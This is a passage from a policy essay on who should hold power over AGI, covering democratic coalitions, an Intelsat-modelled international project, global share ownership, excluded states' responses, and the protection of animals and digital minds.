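| Nine heads of government | 9 | 0.0009 | 0.09 |
| A cabinet | 25 | 0.0025 | 0.13 |
| The US Congress | 535 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Icelanders | 400,000 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
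| Americans | 340 million | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Everyone | 8 billion | 0.50 | 0.50 |

MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, make a similar point by counting powers of ten. Going from one ruler to a hundred million people adds eight powers of ten, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more. If the table is right, even that overstates the gain from the second step, which is zero.

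There are two exceptions. If people value their private projects billions of times as much as a consensus good, as in the $100 trillion example, neither one nation nor a small coalition has enough people to make funding the consensus good worthwhile. And if a single destroyer could ruin everything, sharing power among the people of a large nation is hardly safer than sharing it among all of humanity. If 1 in 100 million people were destroyers, the United States would probably have three or four.

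### Who would hold power within each arrangement

The large numbers in the table apply only if citizens can direct whoever controls the AI. MacAskill and Hadshar describe how the first project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work) could turn into a world government without anyone planning it. Someone has to have the final say over which rules the AI follows, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. If AI then improved very quickly, the project might automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and keep everyone else out of space. The board could still hand power back, but nobody could force it to. This is only one scenario, and it is less likely if progress is slow or the project depends on outsiders for chips.

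If a private company ran the project, the board would represent the company's largest shareholders at best and its chief executive at worst. MacAskill and Hadshar think a government would probably take over such a company before it could rule anyone, which is one reason they prefer a project that governments lead from the start.

A government project could be controlled by just as few people. Bostrom (2025) notes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that Congress had little oversight of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed, and Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt's death. An AGI project run this way would belong in the top rows of the table, even in a constitutional democracy.

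Involving several governments makes it less likely that the project will be turned into an autocracy. In a deliberately simple model, MacAskill and Hadshar suppose that the leader of a democracy has a 20 percent chance of wanting to rule as an autocrat. If n leaders would have to cooperate to make that happen, the chance that they all want to is 0.2ⁿ, or 0.16 percent with four leaders. Over five successive sets of leaders, the chance that everyone in at least one set wants autocracy is 67 percent with one country in charge and about 0.8 percent with four.

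These figures assume that the leaders' intentions are independent. A reader, Ebenezer Dukakis, objected that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with compatriots. Once national elections affected who ruled the world, the same movement might compete in all of them and win several at once. If the leaders' intentions had a correlation of 0.3 (again with a beta distribution), the chance that all four wanted autocracy would be 3.3 percent, about 20 times the original figure but still far below 20 percent. A more serious problem is that n is the number of leaders whose cooperation is necessary, which may be far smaller than the number of members. If one country holds most of the votes and computers, n could be 1.

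### National goods

People from the same country also resemble one another more than people from different countries do. Based on the survey correlations given earlier, one nation counts as at most about eight independent value systems on altruism and four on religion. This similarity limits how well a nation can hedge, but it matters less for finding a few people with rare values.

A shared nationality also affects which goods people fund together. In Forethought's example, a nationalist values benefits to his nation 100 times as much as a good that all humanity values. He can make a deal with a billion compatriots to fund the national good, or with ten billion people to fund the global one. The global deal would raise ten times as much money, but he values each dollar spent on the global good a hundredth as much, so he prefers the national deal by a factor of ten.

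If everyone has equal resources, he would switch to the global deal only if it included more than 100 times as many people as the national one, so his choice depends on who else holds power. The table shows how strongly an American would have to favour national goods before choosing them. This threshold is the number of power holders divided by the number of Americans. The coalition is the nine-country group described below, with about 760 million people.

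| Who holds power | Weight on national goods, relative to global ones, above which Americans choose them |
|---|---|
| Americans only | 1 |
| Coalition of nine democracies | 2.2 |
| Everyone | 24 |

If only Americans hold power, they have no foreigners to make deals with, so even a slight preference for national goods would lead them to choose those over global ones. With all of humanity included, an American who values national goods ten times as much as global ones would still choose the global deal. A New Zealander would do so even if she valued national goods a thousand times as much, because she has so few compatriots. Simply counting the people who hold power would miss this reason to include everyone. How much it matters depends on what the national good is. Galaxies full of flourishing people who speak English might be nearly as good as the global alternative, while galaxies full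 of monuments would be worth almost nothing.

Forethought also suggests that adding people can make national deals more likely, but its illustration doesn't work as printed. Twenty people, two from each of ten nations, value national glory at 0.8 and a shared good at 0.11, on a scale where a copy of themselves is worth 1. Forethought expects each pair to fund national glory, but that would give each person 1.6 units, compared with 2.2 if all twenty funded the shared good. Pairs would choose glory only if they valued the shared good at less than 0.08. Doubling the number of people in every nation doubles the value of both deals, so it can lead people to give up private projects for a national deal, but not to give up the global deal for one.

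### The case for a democratic lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States and its allies must build superintelligence before China does. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed a similar strategy that year in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under Amodei's plan, a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, slow its adversaries' access to chips and gain military superiority. It would then offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support. Anthropic would probably gain from such a policy, though that doesn't show the argument is wrong.

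One premise is that whoever builds superintelligence first could dominate everyone else. This is plausible if AI improves itself very quickly. If progress is slower, or several countries control parts of the supply chain, coming second would be much less dangerous and countries would gain less from racing.

The argument for democracies taking the lead also assumes that an autocracy will lead if they don't. But it's possible that nobody gains a decisive lead, either because the main powers agree to slow down or because they stay roughly level. The argument works only if those outcomes are unlikely or unstable.

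Aschenbrenner also argues that a lead of a year or two would give developers time to make superintelligence safe, which a lead of a month or two would not. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) questions whether merging Western projects would produce such a lead. Pooling computing power would speed up the work, but bureaucracy could slow it down, and China might respond by merging its own projects. If the Western projects merged to beat China, politicians might also find it harder to pause at the critical moment, even with a large lead.

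The argument also assumes that democracies would use great power better than autocracies, and would remain democracies while they held it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) expects democratic governments to allow more moral reflection, compromise and trade. In the earlier models, these are what make diverse power holders valuable, so the difference between democracies and autocracies could be large. But no democracy has yet had a government whose soldiers and officials were all machines, so it is unclear whether elections could restrain one. Amodei acknowledges the danger in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He wants democracies to arm themselves with AI but would forbid them to use it for mass surveillance or mass propaganda against their own citizens. He also lists AI companies among those who might seize power.

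The case for racing depends on autocratic rule being far worse than democratic rule, and on a race adding little to the risk of disaster. Suppose the future would be worth 0.30 under a democratic coalition, 0.05 under an autocracy, and 0 after a war or AI takeover. Without a race, the chance of war or AI takeover is 10 percent, and democracies lead in 70 percent of the remaining cases. With a race, the chance of war or AI takeover rises to 20 percent, and democracies lead in 85 percent of the remaining cases. The expected value is then 0.20 without a race and 0.21 with one. If the future under an autocracy were worth 0.15 instead, the expected values would be 0.23 and 0.22, and racing would be slightly worse.

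### Why some would leave autocracies' citizens out

A coalition of democracies also excludes billions of people who never chose their governments. MacAskill and Hadshar defend this partly on practical grounds. The United States is unlikely to give up as much power as a world democracy would require, they argue, and pushing for a world democracy might end with the United States acting alone. They add that most beings who matter morally will live in the future or are animals or digital minds, so neither a coalition nor a world democracy would represent them.

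Their most controversial reason is that a world electorate might vote for authoritarian rule. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. In the countries most likely to join a multilateral project, the figure was 31 percent. This difference could be decisive under majority rule, since only the first figure is a majority.

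The survey is weak support for such a large exclusion. The listed countries don't include China, Pakistan or Russia, and people who would accept a strong leader at home may not want a foreign one ruling the world. A constitution could also prevent a simple majority from abolishing free elections. That would deal with the danger directly, without taking the vote away from the many people in excluded countries who oppose strongmen.

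How many people a democratic coalition excludes depends on how democracy is defined. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that rates political systems, reported in its *Democracy Report 2025* that 28 percent of the world's people lived in democracies in 2024, and only about 12 percent in liberal ones. V-Dem classifies India as an autocracy, and counting it as a democracy would raise the first figure to about 46 percent.

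### A project modelled on Intelsat

Forethought's proposal would include far fewer people than that. Its nine founding members are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which have about 9 percent of the world's population. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to making advanced chips. Forethought leaves out Taiwan to make it easier for China to join later, and leaves China off the list of founders because it expects the United States to refuse. It admits the list is unrepresentative and unjust to most of humanity, but thinks the alternative may be one nation making every decision.

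The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes and could make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI or whether to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, so any four founders could block them. Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project, and the project would hire companies to do the work.

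The model is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began in 1964 with 60.1 percent of the votes and a guaranteed minimum of 50.5 percent. Important decisions also needed votes worth 12.5 percent from other members. For some of these decisions, this fell to 8.5 percent if talks stalled for 60 days, so that European members couldn't block a decision forever. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. Intelsat covered every inhabited continent by 1969, and a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40 percent.

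This shows that a dominant country will sometimes share control of an important technology, and even accept a smaller share later. The United States had a political reason to share, since it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War. But it couldn't have used satellites to make its partners powerless. An AGI project might give its strongest member that ability before the permanent agreement was due. Forethought's draft treaty sets that deadline at five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first. A country that no longer needed its partners would have little reason to accept a cap of 40 percent.

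Forethought therefore adds physical safeguards. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founding member's leaders would have access to kill switches. The project would encrypt the *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and split the key among the nine founders so that using the weights required six of them to agree. If the encryption works, adding members can make theft harder, because a spy would have to succeed in several countries. If each country had an independent 2 percent chance of leaking what it held, the chance of at least one leak would be about 17 percent if each held a complete copy of the weights, while the chance of the six leaks needed to rebuild a split key would be negligible. But the project has to decrypt the weights to run the system, and staff can still leak research ideas, which the encryption doesn't protect.

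### Independent checks and speed

Forethought's work is divided on whether there should be a single project. In a 2024 note, it tentatively concluded that merging all Western projects would probably be harmful, because it would remove rival developers with the skill to notice hidden loyalties and a reason to expose them. Rivals also compete to sell their best systems, which gives the rest of the world access to advanced AI. A single project could promise the same access, but it could break that promise without losing customers to a competitor. By 2026, Forethought tentatively favoured an international project with a monopoly, so that developers could slow down at dangerous moments. The two positions are partly compatible, because the later proposal replaces checks by rival companies with checks by rival governments. Governments have more power than companies to stop an abuse, but may be worse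 at finding one hidden in software.

Agreements among more countries also take longer to negotiate. Intelsat's first agreement took about two years and its permanent one about four. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a proposal for the United States to pause its most advanced AI development for one month once AI crosses agreed thresholds, while countries draft treaties. A month is much shorter than either Intelsat negotiation, so countries would need to settle most of the treaty text beforehand. A project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but permanent members of the Security Council could deadlock it.

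### Selling shares to the world

Bostrom proposes to widen participation without a treaty. In his *open global investment* model, one or more companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people and governments anywhere could buy shares. He calls this basically an improved version of the status quo, and doesn't hold the view with great conviction. The model's main attraction is that it could be set up quickly, since company law and stock markets already exist.

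He argues that it would also be fairer than an American government project, which would exclude 95.8 percent of humanity. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. If all Americans had equal stakes and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership. Taxes on the company's profits would spread the benefits further.

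That comparison works better for money than for power. Bostrom's illustration includes shares with one vote and shares with 1,000. If 1 percent of all shares had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one, the owners of that 1 percent would have 91 percent of the votes. Even if every share had one vote, votes would be unequal, because the richest 1 percent of people own almost half of the world's wealth. People who own nothing would have no vote, though governments and charities could buy shares on their behalf. A few million independent shareholders would be plenty in the bodhisattva model, but the model assumes equal budgets, which shareholders clearly would not have.

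A world electorate has its own fairness problems. MacAskill and Hadshar point out that with one vote per country, people in about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times the voting power of an American. With one vote per person, a country could take control by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. They would therefore fix each country's votes in advance, although fixed votes could become very unfair as populations changed. Forethought's Intelsat design is unfair from the start. It reserves 10 percent of the equity for countries that stop training advanced models. Half of that is divided equally among them and half by population. India would get roughly 1 percent, so each American would have around 200 times the weight of each Indian unless India bought more.

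### Whether democracies would share the gains

Supporters of a democratic lead often answer complaints about exclusion by promising that everyone will benefit. Foreign aid gives some idea of how well democracies might keep such promises. The OECD reports that members of its aid committee, mostly rich democracies, gave 0.33 percent of their national income in aid in 2024, less than half the United Nations target. Aid also depends on domestic politics. The US government credits its HIV programme, PEPFAR, with saving about 25 million lives since 2003, yet the United States closed its main aid agency in 2025.

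COVID-19 vaccines are a closer comparison, because they were a valuable new technology in short supply. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, while most people in rich countries had received two. Democracies shared much more once they had vaccinated their own citizens. Earlier, Britain and France extended voting rights at home while ruling colonies whose people mostly had no vote. Elections make governments answer to voters, and outsiders depend on those voters' goodwill.

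However, if power holders are wealthy enough, even a little generosity would greatly benefit everyone else. Bostrom calculates that if one person owned 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1 percent of them, everyone alive could have about ten solar systems. If a democratic coalition gave outsiders 0.33 percent of the 20 billion reachable galaxies, they would receive about 66 million, or one for every 110 people. The promise that nobody will be poor is therefore fairly credible, despite the record on aid.

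But sharing wealth in this way shares little power. The coalition would still decide what to do with the other 99.67 percent of resources, and on a linear view nearly all of the value depends on that decision. Outsiders would at least have something to trade, and those who cared most about distant galaxies could buy some. However, they could receive a generous share without having consented to the arrangement.

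### How excluded states might respond

Governments that expect to lose all influence may try to stop a rival's bid for dominance rather than rely on its generosity. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe how a state could escalate from spying and cyberattacks on training runs to strikes on data centres. They call the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. To keep it stable, they suggest that states make clear in advance what would provoke each response and build data centres away from cities.

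Forethought thinks China might also speed up its own work, try harder to steal model weights, or blockade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A coalition would have fewer outsiders to fear than a single country, but it would look more threatening to those that remained. Deterrence by sabotage works only if rivals can see how close a project is to success and still have time to act. If neither side can tell how close the other is, each may attack too early or too late.

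Excluded states would have less reason to attack if they expected to do well under the project. Suppose a state is promised 10 percent of what it wants, and sabotage would bring it 5 percent after counting the risks. If the state thinks the promise has a 30 percent chance of being kept, the promise is worth only 3 percent and sabotage looks better. At 60 percent, the promise is worth 6 percent and the state should leave the project alone. Making a promise more believable can therefore matter as much as making it more generous.

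Forethought would offer countries that stop training advanced models cheap access to the project's AI, trade in AI products, some equity and a commitment not to violate their sovereignty. Those that refused would lose all AI-related trade. But only founding members would have kill switches, so everyone else would have to trust the commitment. Bostrom suggests giving foreign countries keys that would let a large enough group of them halt the data centres. He also hopes that rival countries' elites would own shares and so be reluctant to destroy their investments. He accepts that this wouldn't persuade America's rivals to abandon their projects today, though it might make those projects less urgent.

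The United States and China have so far discussed much narrower subjects. Their officials first met to discuss AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks, with the next scheduled for November at the latest. An incident channel could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, which would reduce one cause of sabotage. But it gives neither country a share in the other's project, and the joint gains from an agreement to share power will shrink if one country pulls ahead while they talk.

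## Beings who hold no share of power

Even if every living adult had an equal share of power, most of the beings affected by their decisions would have none. Farmers slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, about ten times the number of living people. Future people can't vote before they exist. They normally take over from earlier generations, but a lock-in could fix what their world is like before they can. AI systems might also belong in this group if some of them can suffer. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) calls the most likely candidates *digital minds* and regards them as largely hypothetical for now. Today's systems would matter morally for their own sake only if most mainstream theories of morality or cognition are wrong, or if the systems meet those theories' requirements in some non-obvious way.

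Narrower control would also leave most humans without power. If the proposed coalition of nine democracies held all the power, about 7.2 billion people would have none. Rule by one person would exclude every other human.

### Patrons and representatives

Beings without power can be protected by patrons or representatives. A *patron* has power and happens to care about them. A *representative* holds power and has a duty to use it on their behalf. Children can't vote, so they depend on patrons, and they have many because many voters are parents. Animals and digital minds have fewer patrons.

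Suppose 1 percent of people would use whatever power they had to make sure that animals and digital minds lived well. A single ruler chosen at random would then have a 1 percent chance of protecting all of these beings and a 99 percent chance of protecting none. A random group of 100 power holders would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one person who would use their power this way, and a group of 1,000 would almost certainly include one.

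But one patron may not achieve much. If all power holders do as they like within their own shares, the expected share of resources where such beings live well is 1 percent whatever the group's size, as in the first hedging example. Dividing power helps only if patrons can influence other power holders by persuading them, passing laws or paying them.

How much patrons can achieve by paying for good treatment depends on what it costs. Let *a* be the fraction of resources that patrons control, and *b* the fraction of a share's output that its owner loses by treating everyone in it well. Patrons who spend all their output on good treatment can cover this loss in at most *a*/*b* of all shares, including their own. In the table, *a* is 1 percent.

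| Output lost by treating beings well | Resources where they live well, without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 100% |
| 5% | 1% | 20% |
| 50% | 1% | 2% |

Few patrons would spend everything they had, so the real figures would be lower. Some owners might also threaten cruelty just to get paid. A law against mistreatment avoids both problems, but patrons need enough votes to pass it.

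Any mistreatment that continues could outweigh a lot of good. In draft work, MacAskill estimates that bads such as suffering should get roughly 4 to 10 times as much weight as goods such as happiness. If 2 percent of all resources went to minds whose suffering was as intense as the best lives are happy, the future's score would fall by 0.08 to 0.20. Ordinary neglect would rarely cause such intense suffering, but it could affect minds that use far more than 2 percent of resources.

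### When kindness is cheap

Most people who harm animals do it because they want cheap food and better treatment costs more, not out of cruelty. If an extra $20 would give each of those 80 billion animals a good life, the total would be $1.6 trillion a year, or about 1.5 percent of everything the world produces. In an economy a thousand times larger, treating the same number of animals well would cost 0.0015 percent of output. Even someone who cared very little might pay that, and factories that grew meat from cells could remove the cost entirely.

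If the number of vulnerable beings grows along with the economy, the share of output given up to treat them well does not shrink. This would be true of digital workers. If treating them well slowed their work by 5 percent, output would be 5 percent lower however rich the world became. A power holder who valued his private projects in proportion to the resources they received would lose 5 percent of what he wanted, so he would need to care about the workers quite a lot to treat them well. Developers might avoid the conflict by designing minds that enjoy their work, though people disagree about whether that would be kind.

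Sometimes the vulnerable beings are part of what the owner wants. Forethought's models of private spending include owners who simulate themselves. If those simulations were conscious, they would be digital minds, each entirely dependent on one owner. Someone who loved wilderness might fill planets with ecosystems in which most animals starved or were eaten young. Wealth doesn't make such owners more willing to change their plans.

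Vast resources make it easier to share with beings who want different things. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that would get far more wellbeing than humans from the same resources. They consider giving these minds 99.99 percent of all resources and humans 0.01 percent. A total utilitarian would consider this about 99.99 percent as good as giving the digital minds everything. Humans might consider it more than 90 percent as good as keeping everything, because their tiny share would still make them enormously rich. The human estimate assumes that additional resources matter less to people the more they already have. People who wanted every galaxy for themselves would feel they had lost nearly everything.

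### How voters have treated farm animals

Animals already live in democracies where they cannot vote. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) found that 91 percent of American adults surveyed agreed that society should protect animals' welfare for its own sake. Yet in another representative American sample, described in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026), 90 percent of people ate meat without restrictions. Someone can eat meat and still want farmers to treat animals well, but these results suggest that asking people whether they care reveals little about what they will give up.

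Referendums are a better test because the result can cost voters money. In September 2022, Swiss voters considered a constitutional ban on factory farming. According to the Swiss government's *Factory Farming Initiative*, farms and imported animal products would have had to meet at least the 2018 standards of Bio Suisse, an organic label, for housing, outdoor access, slaughter and group size. The government warned that this would raise food prices and breach trade agreements. Naoki Peter of the campaign group Sentience Politics explained after the vote that farmers would have had up to 25 years to adapt.

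Swiss voters rejected the factory farming ban by 62.9 percent to 37.1 percent, according to the provisional count in The Poultry Site's *Swiss reject initiative to ban factory farming* (2022). Early polls had been close to even, and opponents did over ten percentage points better than pollsters expected, according to Food Ingredients First's *Swiss reject ban on factory farming averting price crisis flags industry*.

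California's voters reached almost exactly the opposite result in 2018, when 62.7 percent approved Proposition 12. This law set minimum space for egg-laying hens, breeding pigs and calves raised for veal, and banned the sale of products from other states that didn't meet the standards (CBS News, 2018). The US Supreme Court upheld it in 2023. But Proposition 12 required much less than the Swiss proposal. Opponents objected that it betrayed animals because it allowed cages until at least 2022 and gave each hen just one square foot (California Secretary of State, 2018).

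The two votes suggest that a broad electorate will end some of the worst practices when the cost seems modest, but will hesitate to change a whole industry. Peter says the Swiss campaign was mainly about whether existing law was already strict enough, so some people may have voted no because they believed the animals were well protected, rather than out of indifference.

Voting can help animals more than shopping does. Forethought lists an end to factory farming as a possible moral public good. Someone who buys cheap eggs may still vote for a law that raises everyone's egg prices, because the law would help millions of hens, while buying higher-welfare eggs herself would help very few. A single ruler could impose the change immediately, but he doesn't have this reason to treat animals better when making laws than when shopping.

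### What people would grant to digital minds

Americans are much less willing to protect AI systems than animals. Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 825 adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. They defined subjective experience as having a first-person point of view, with perceptions and feelings such as pain. The table gives the percentage who agreed that society should protect each group's welfare for its own sake.

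| Whose welfare | US public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96% | 98% |
| Animals | 91% | 91% |
| Business corporations and organisations | 49% | 47% |
| AI with subjective experience | 43% | 46% |
| AI without subjective experience | 22% | 12% |

Americans seem more willing to protect AI systems with subjective experience than to share power with them. When Dreksler and colleagues asked about an AI system that respondents were confident had subjective experience, 48 percent of the US public supported legal protection from harm and 28 percent opposed it. Only 36 percent supported granting such a system some civil and political rights, while 48 percent opposed this.

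The Lion's *Poll* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey in which 77 percent of registered US voters said AI should always be a tool that humans control. Only 11 percent thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood, compared with 21 percent of those aged 18 to 29. Voters were not asked to assume that the systems could feel anything, so the results are weak evidence of how they would treat a mind they believed was suffering.

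Experience with AI might soften these views. Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* (2025) reports that, of 353 people who use AI for mental health, 38 percent favoured limited rights for advanced AI, 8 percent favoured rights similar to humans', and 34 percent favoured none. But these users may already have been more sympathetic to AI before they used it.

In the late 2024 survey that Pauketat and colleagues describe, 66 percent of respondents supported a ban on developing sentient AI. A ban would completely prevent the mistreatment of digital minds, and a temporary one would lose little value in the long run. But a permanent ban could lose most of the future's value if the best futures contain vast numbers of flourishing digital minds.

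### What abolition and wider suffrage show

Beings without votes have some hope, because people with power can end a terrible wrong against them even at great expense. In 1833 the British Parliament voted to free about 800,000 enslaved people in the colonies. None of them could vote, and neither could most British men. But Parliament treated the slave owners as the ones who deserved compensation, paying them £20 million, roughly 40 percent of the government's annual spending, and giving the people they had enslaved nothing.

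Electorates can also change their minds about whom to include. Swiss men rejected women's suffrage by 67 percent to 33 percent in 1959, then approved it by 66 percent to 34 percent in 1971. Swiss voters may likewise reverse their decision on factory farming.

Women and enslaved people did a great deal to win their own rights. Swiss women campaigned and petitioned for the vote, and tens of thousands of enslaved Jamaicans rebelled less than two years before Parliament voted to abolish slavery. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that Western elites extended the vote to the poor mainly to prevent revolution. If those in power acted mainly out of fear, these precedents give no reason to expect similar concessions to animals or future people, who can't threaten anyone. Digital minds could perhaps argue or refuse to work, unless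 their developers had trained them not to.

Moral concern does not expand steadily. The number of Black voters registered in Louisiana fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904, after the state adopted new rules to exclude them. Factory farming grew to its present size in the century when most democracies gave all adults the vote. Wider suffrage helped the people who gained it, but there is little sign that it helped animals.

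### Votes for minds that can be copied

Digital minds with votes of their own would depend less on unreliable patrons, but Shulman and Bostrom explain why giving them votes is difficult. Software can be copied quickly and exactly, so under a rule of one vote per mind, a rich candidate could win by manufacturing supporters. If one digital mind and all its copies were each copied once a day, they would outnumber eight billion people after 33 days. Giving digital minds the vote would therefore transfer power to whoever owned the most computers.

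Giving all copies of a mind one vote between them would remove the incentive to make copies for their votes. But copies that live separate lives soon have separate interests, and each would have less say as their number grew. A manufacturer could also make small changes to each copy and claim they were different minds. Officials could instead license the creation of new voters, but they would have to monitor computers everywhere and decide which systems have minds. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* notes that it is easier to tell which systems look like moral patients than which are. Votes might therefore go to convincing imitations.

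Under a quota, digital minds as a group could have a fixed share of the seats in a parliament, say 20 percent, so creating more of them wouldn't win the group more seats. The quota could be set too low, however. In 1867 New Zealand reserved four parliamentary seats for Māori, when their population would have justified about 15, and the number stayed at four until the 1990s. A quota also wouldn't stop manufacturers from creating large numbers of digital minds to sway the vote for the reserved seats.

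Guardians could speak for beings that can't vote sensibly or at all. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 and gave it two guardians, one nominated by the government and one by local Māori tribes. Guardians for animals or digital minds could sue on their behalf or hold a share of resources in trust for them. But guardians keep this power only as long as voters allow. Israel's parliament created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 and let it lapse after its first commissioner's term ended in 2006.

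A constitution could instead protect certain interests directly, through a common floor of prohibitions like the one described earlier. Copying doesn't undermine a prohibition, because it gives a thousand copies no more power over other people than it gives one. It would undermine a right to an income, since anyone could make copies to claim more money. Protecting interests therefore seems the most practical starting point, and the surveys suggest that these protections would also be easier to win than votes. But they wouldn't make people use the remaining resources to benefit digital minds, and courts could enforce them only if guardians or inspectors found the violations.

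### Whether shared goods would favour human-like minds

When billions of people pool resources for something they all value, the bias they share affects what they choose. Forethought worries that deals among humans would mostly fund societies of happy humans, even if other kinds of minds could have more joy, freedom or fulfilment with the same resources.

Suppose that unfamiliar minds could flourish ten times as much as human-like ones per unit of resources, but people gave each unit of the unfamiliar minds' flourishing only a twentieth as much weight. People would then value a galaxy of unfamiliar minds half as much as a galaxy of human-like ones, so they would fill every galaxy with human-like minds. If filling all galaxies with unfamiliar minds would score 1, this future would score 0.1.

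Adding more humans wouldn't help. Each person's contribution brings in everyone else's, whichever kind of mind that person funds, so a million people would make the same choice as eight billion. On this question, humanity might count as little more than one independent value system.

One reply is that advocates could hold shares on behalf of other minds. If humans wanted human-like societies in every galaxy, advocates with 1 percent of resources would raise the score only from 0.10 to about 0.11. But if most people cared little about distant space, the same advocates could buy most of it, as the bodhisattvas do, and achieve nearly all the possible value.

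Advocates might accomplish more by persuading people to care more about unfamiliar minds. In this example, people would switch to funding unfamiliar minds once they gave the flourishing of those minds more than a tenth of the weight they gave to that of human-like minds. Raising that weight from a twentieth to just above a tenth would raise the score from 0.1 to nearly 1. But human advocates may share the bias they are supposed to correct, or misunderstand what is good for a very different mind. Digital minds could speak for themselves, but their developers would have shaped what they said, and they might favour minds like their own just as humans do.
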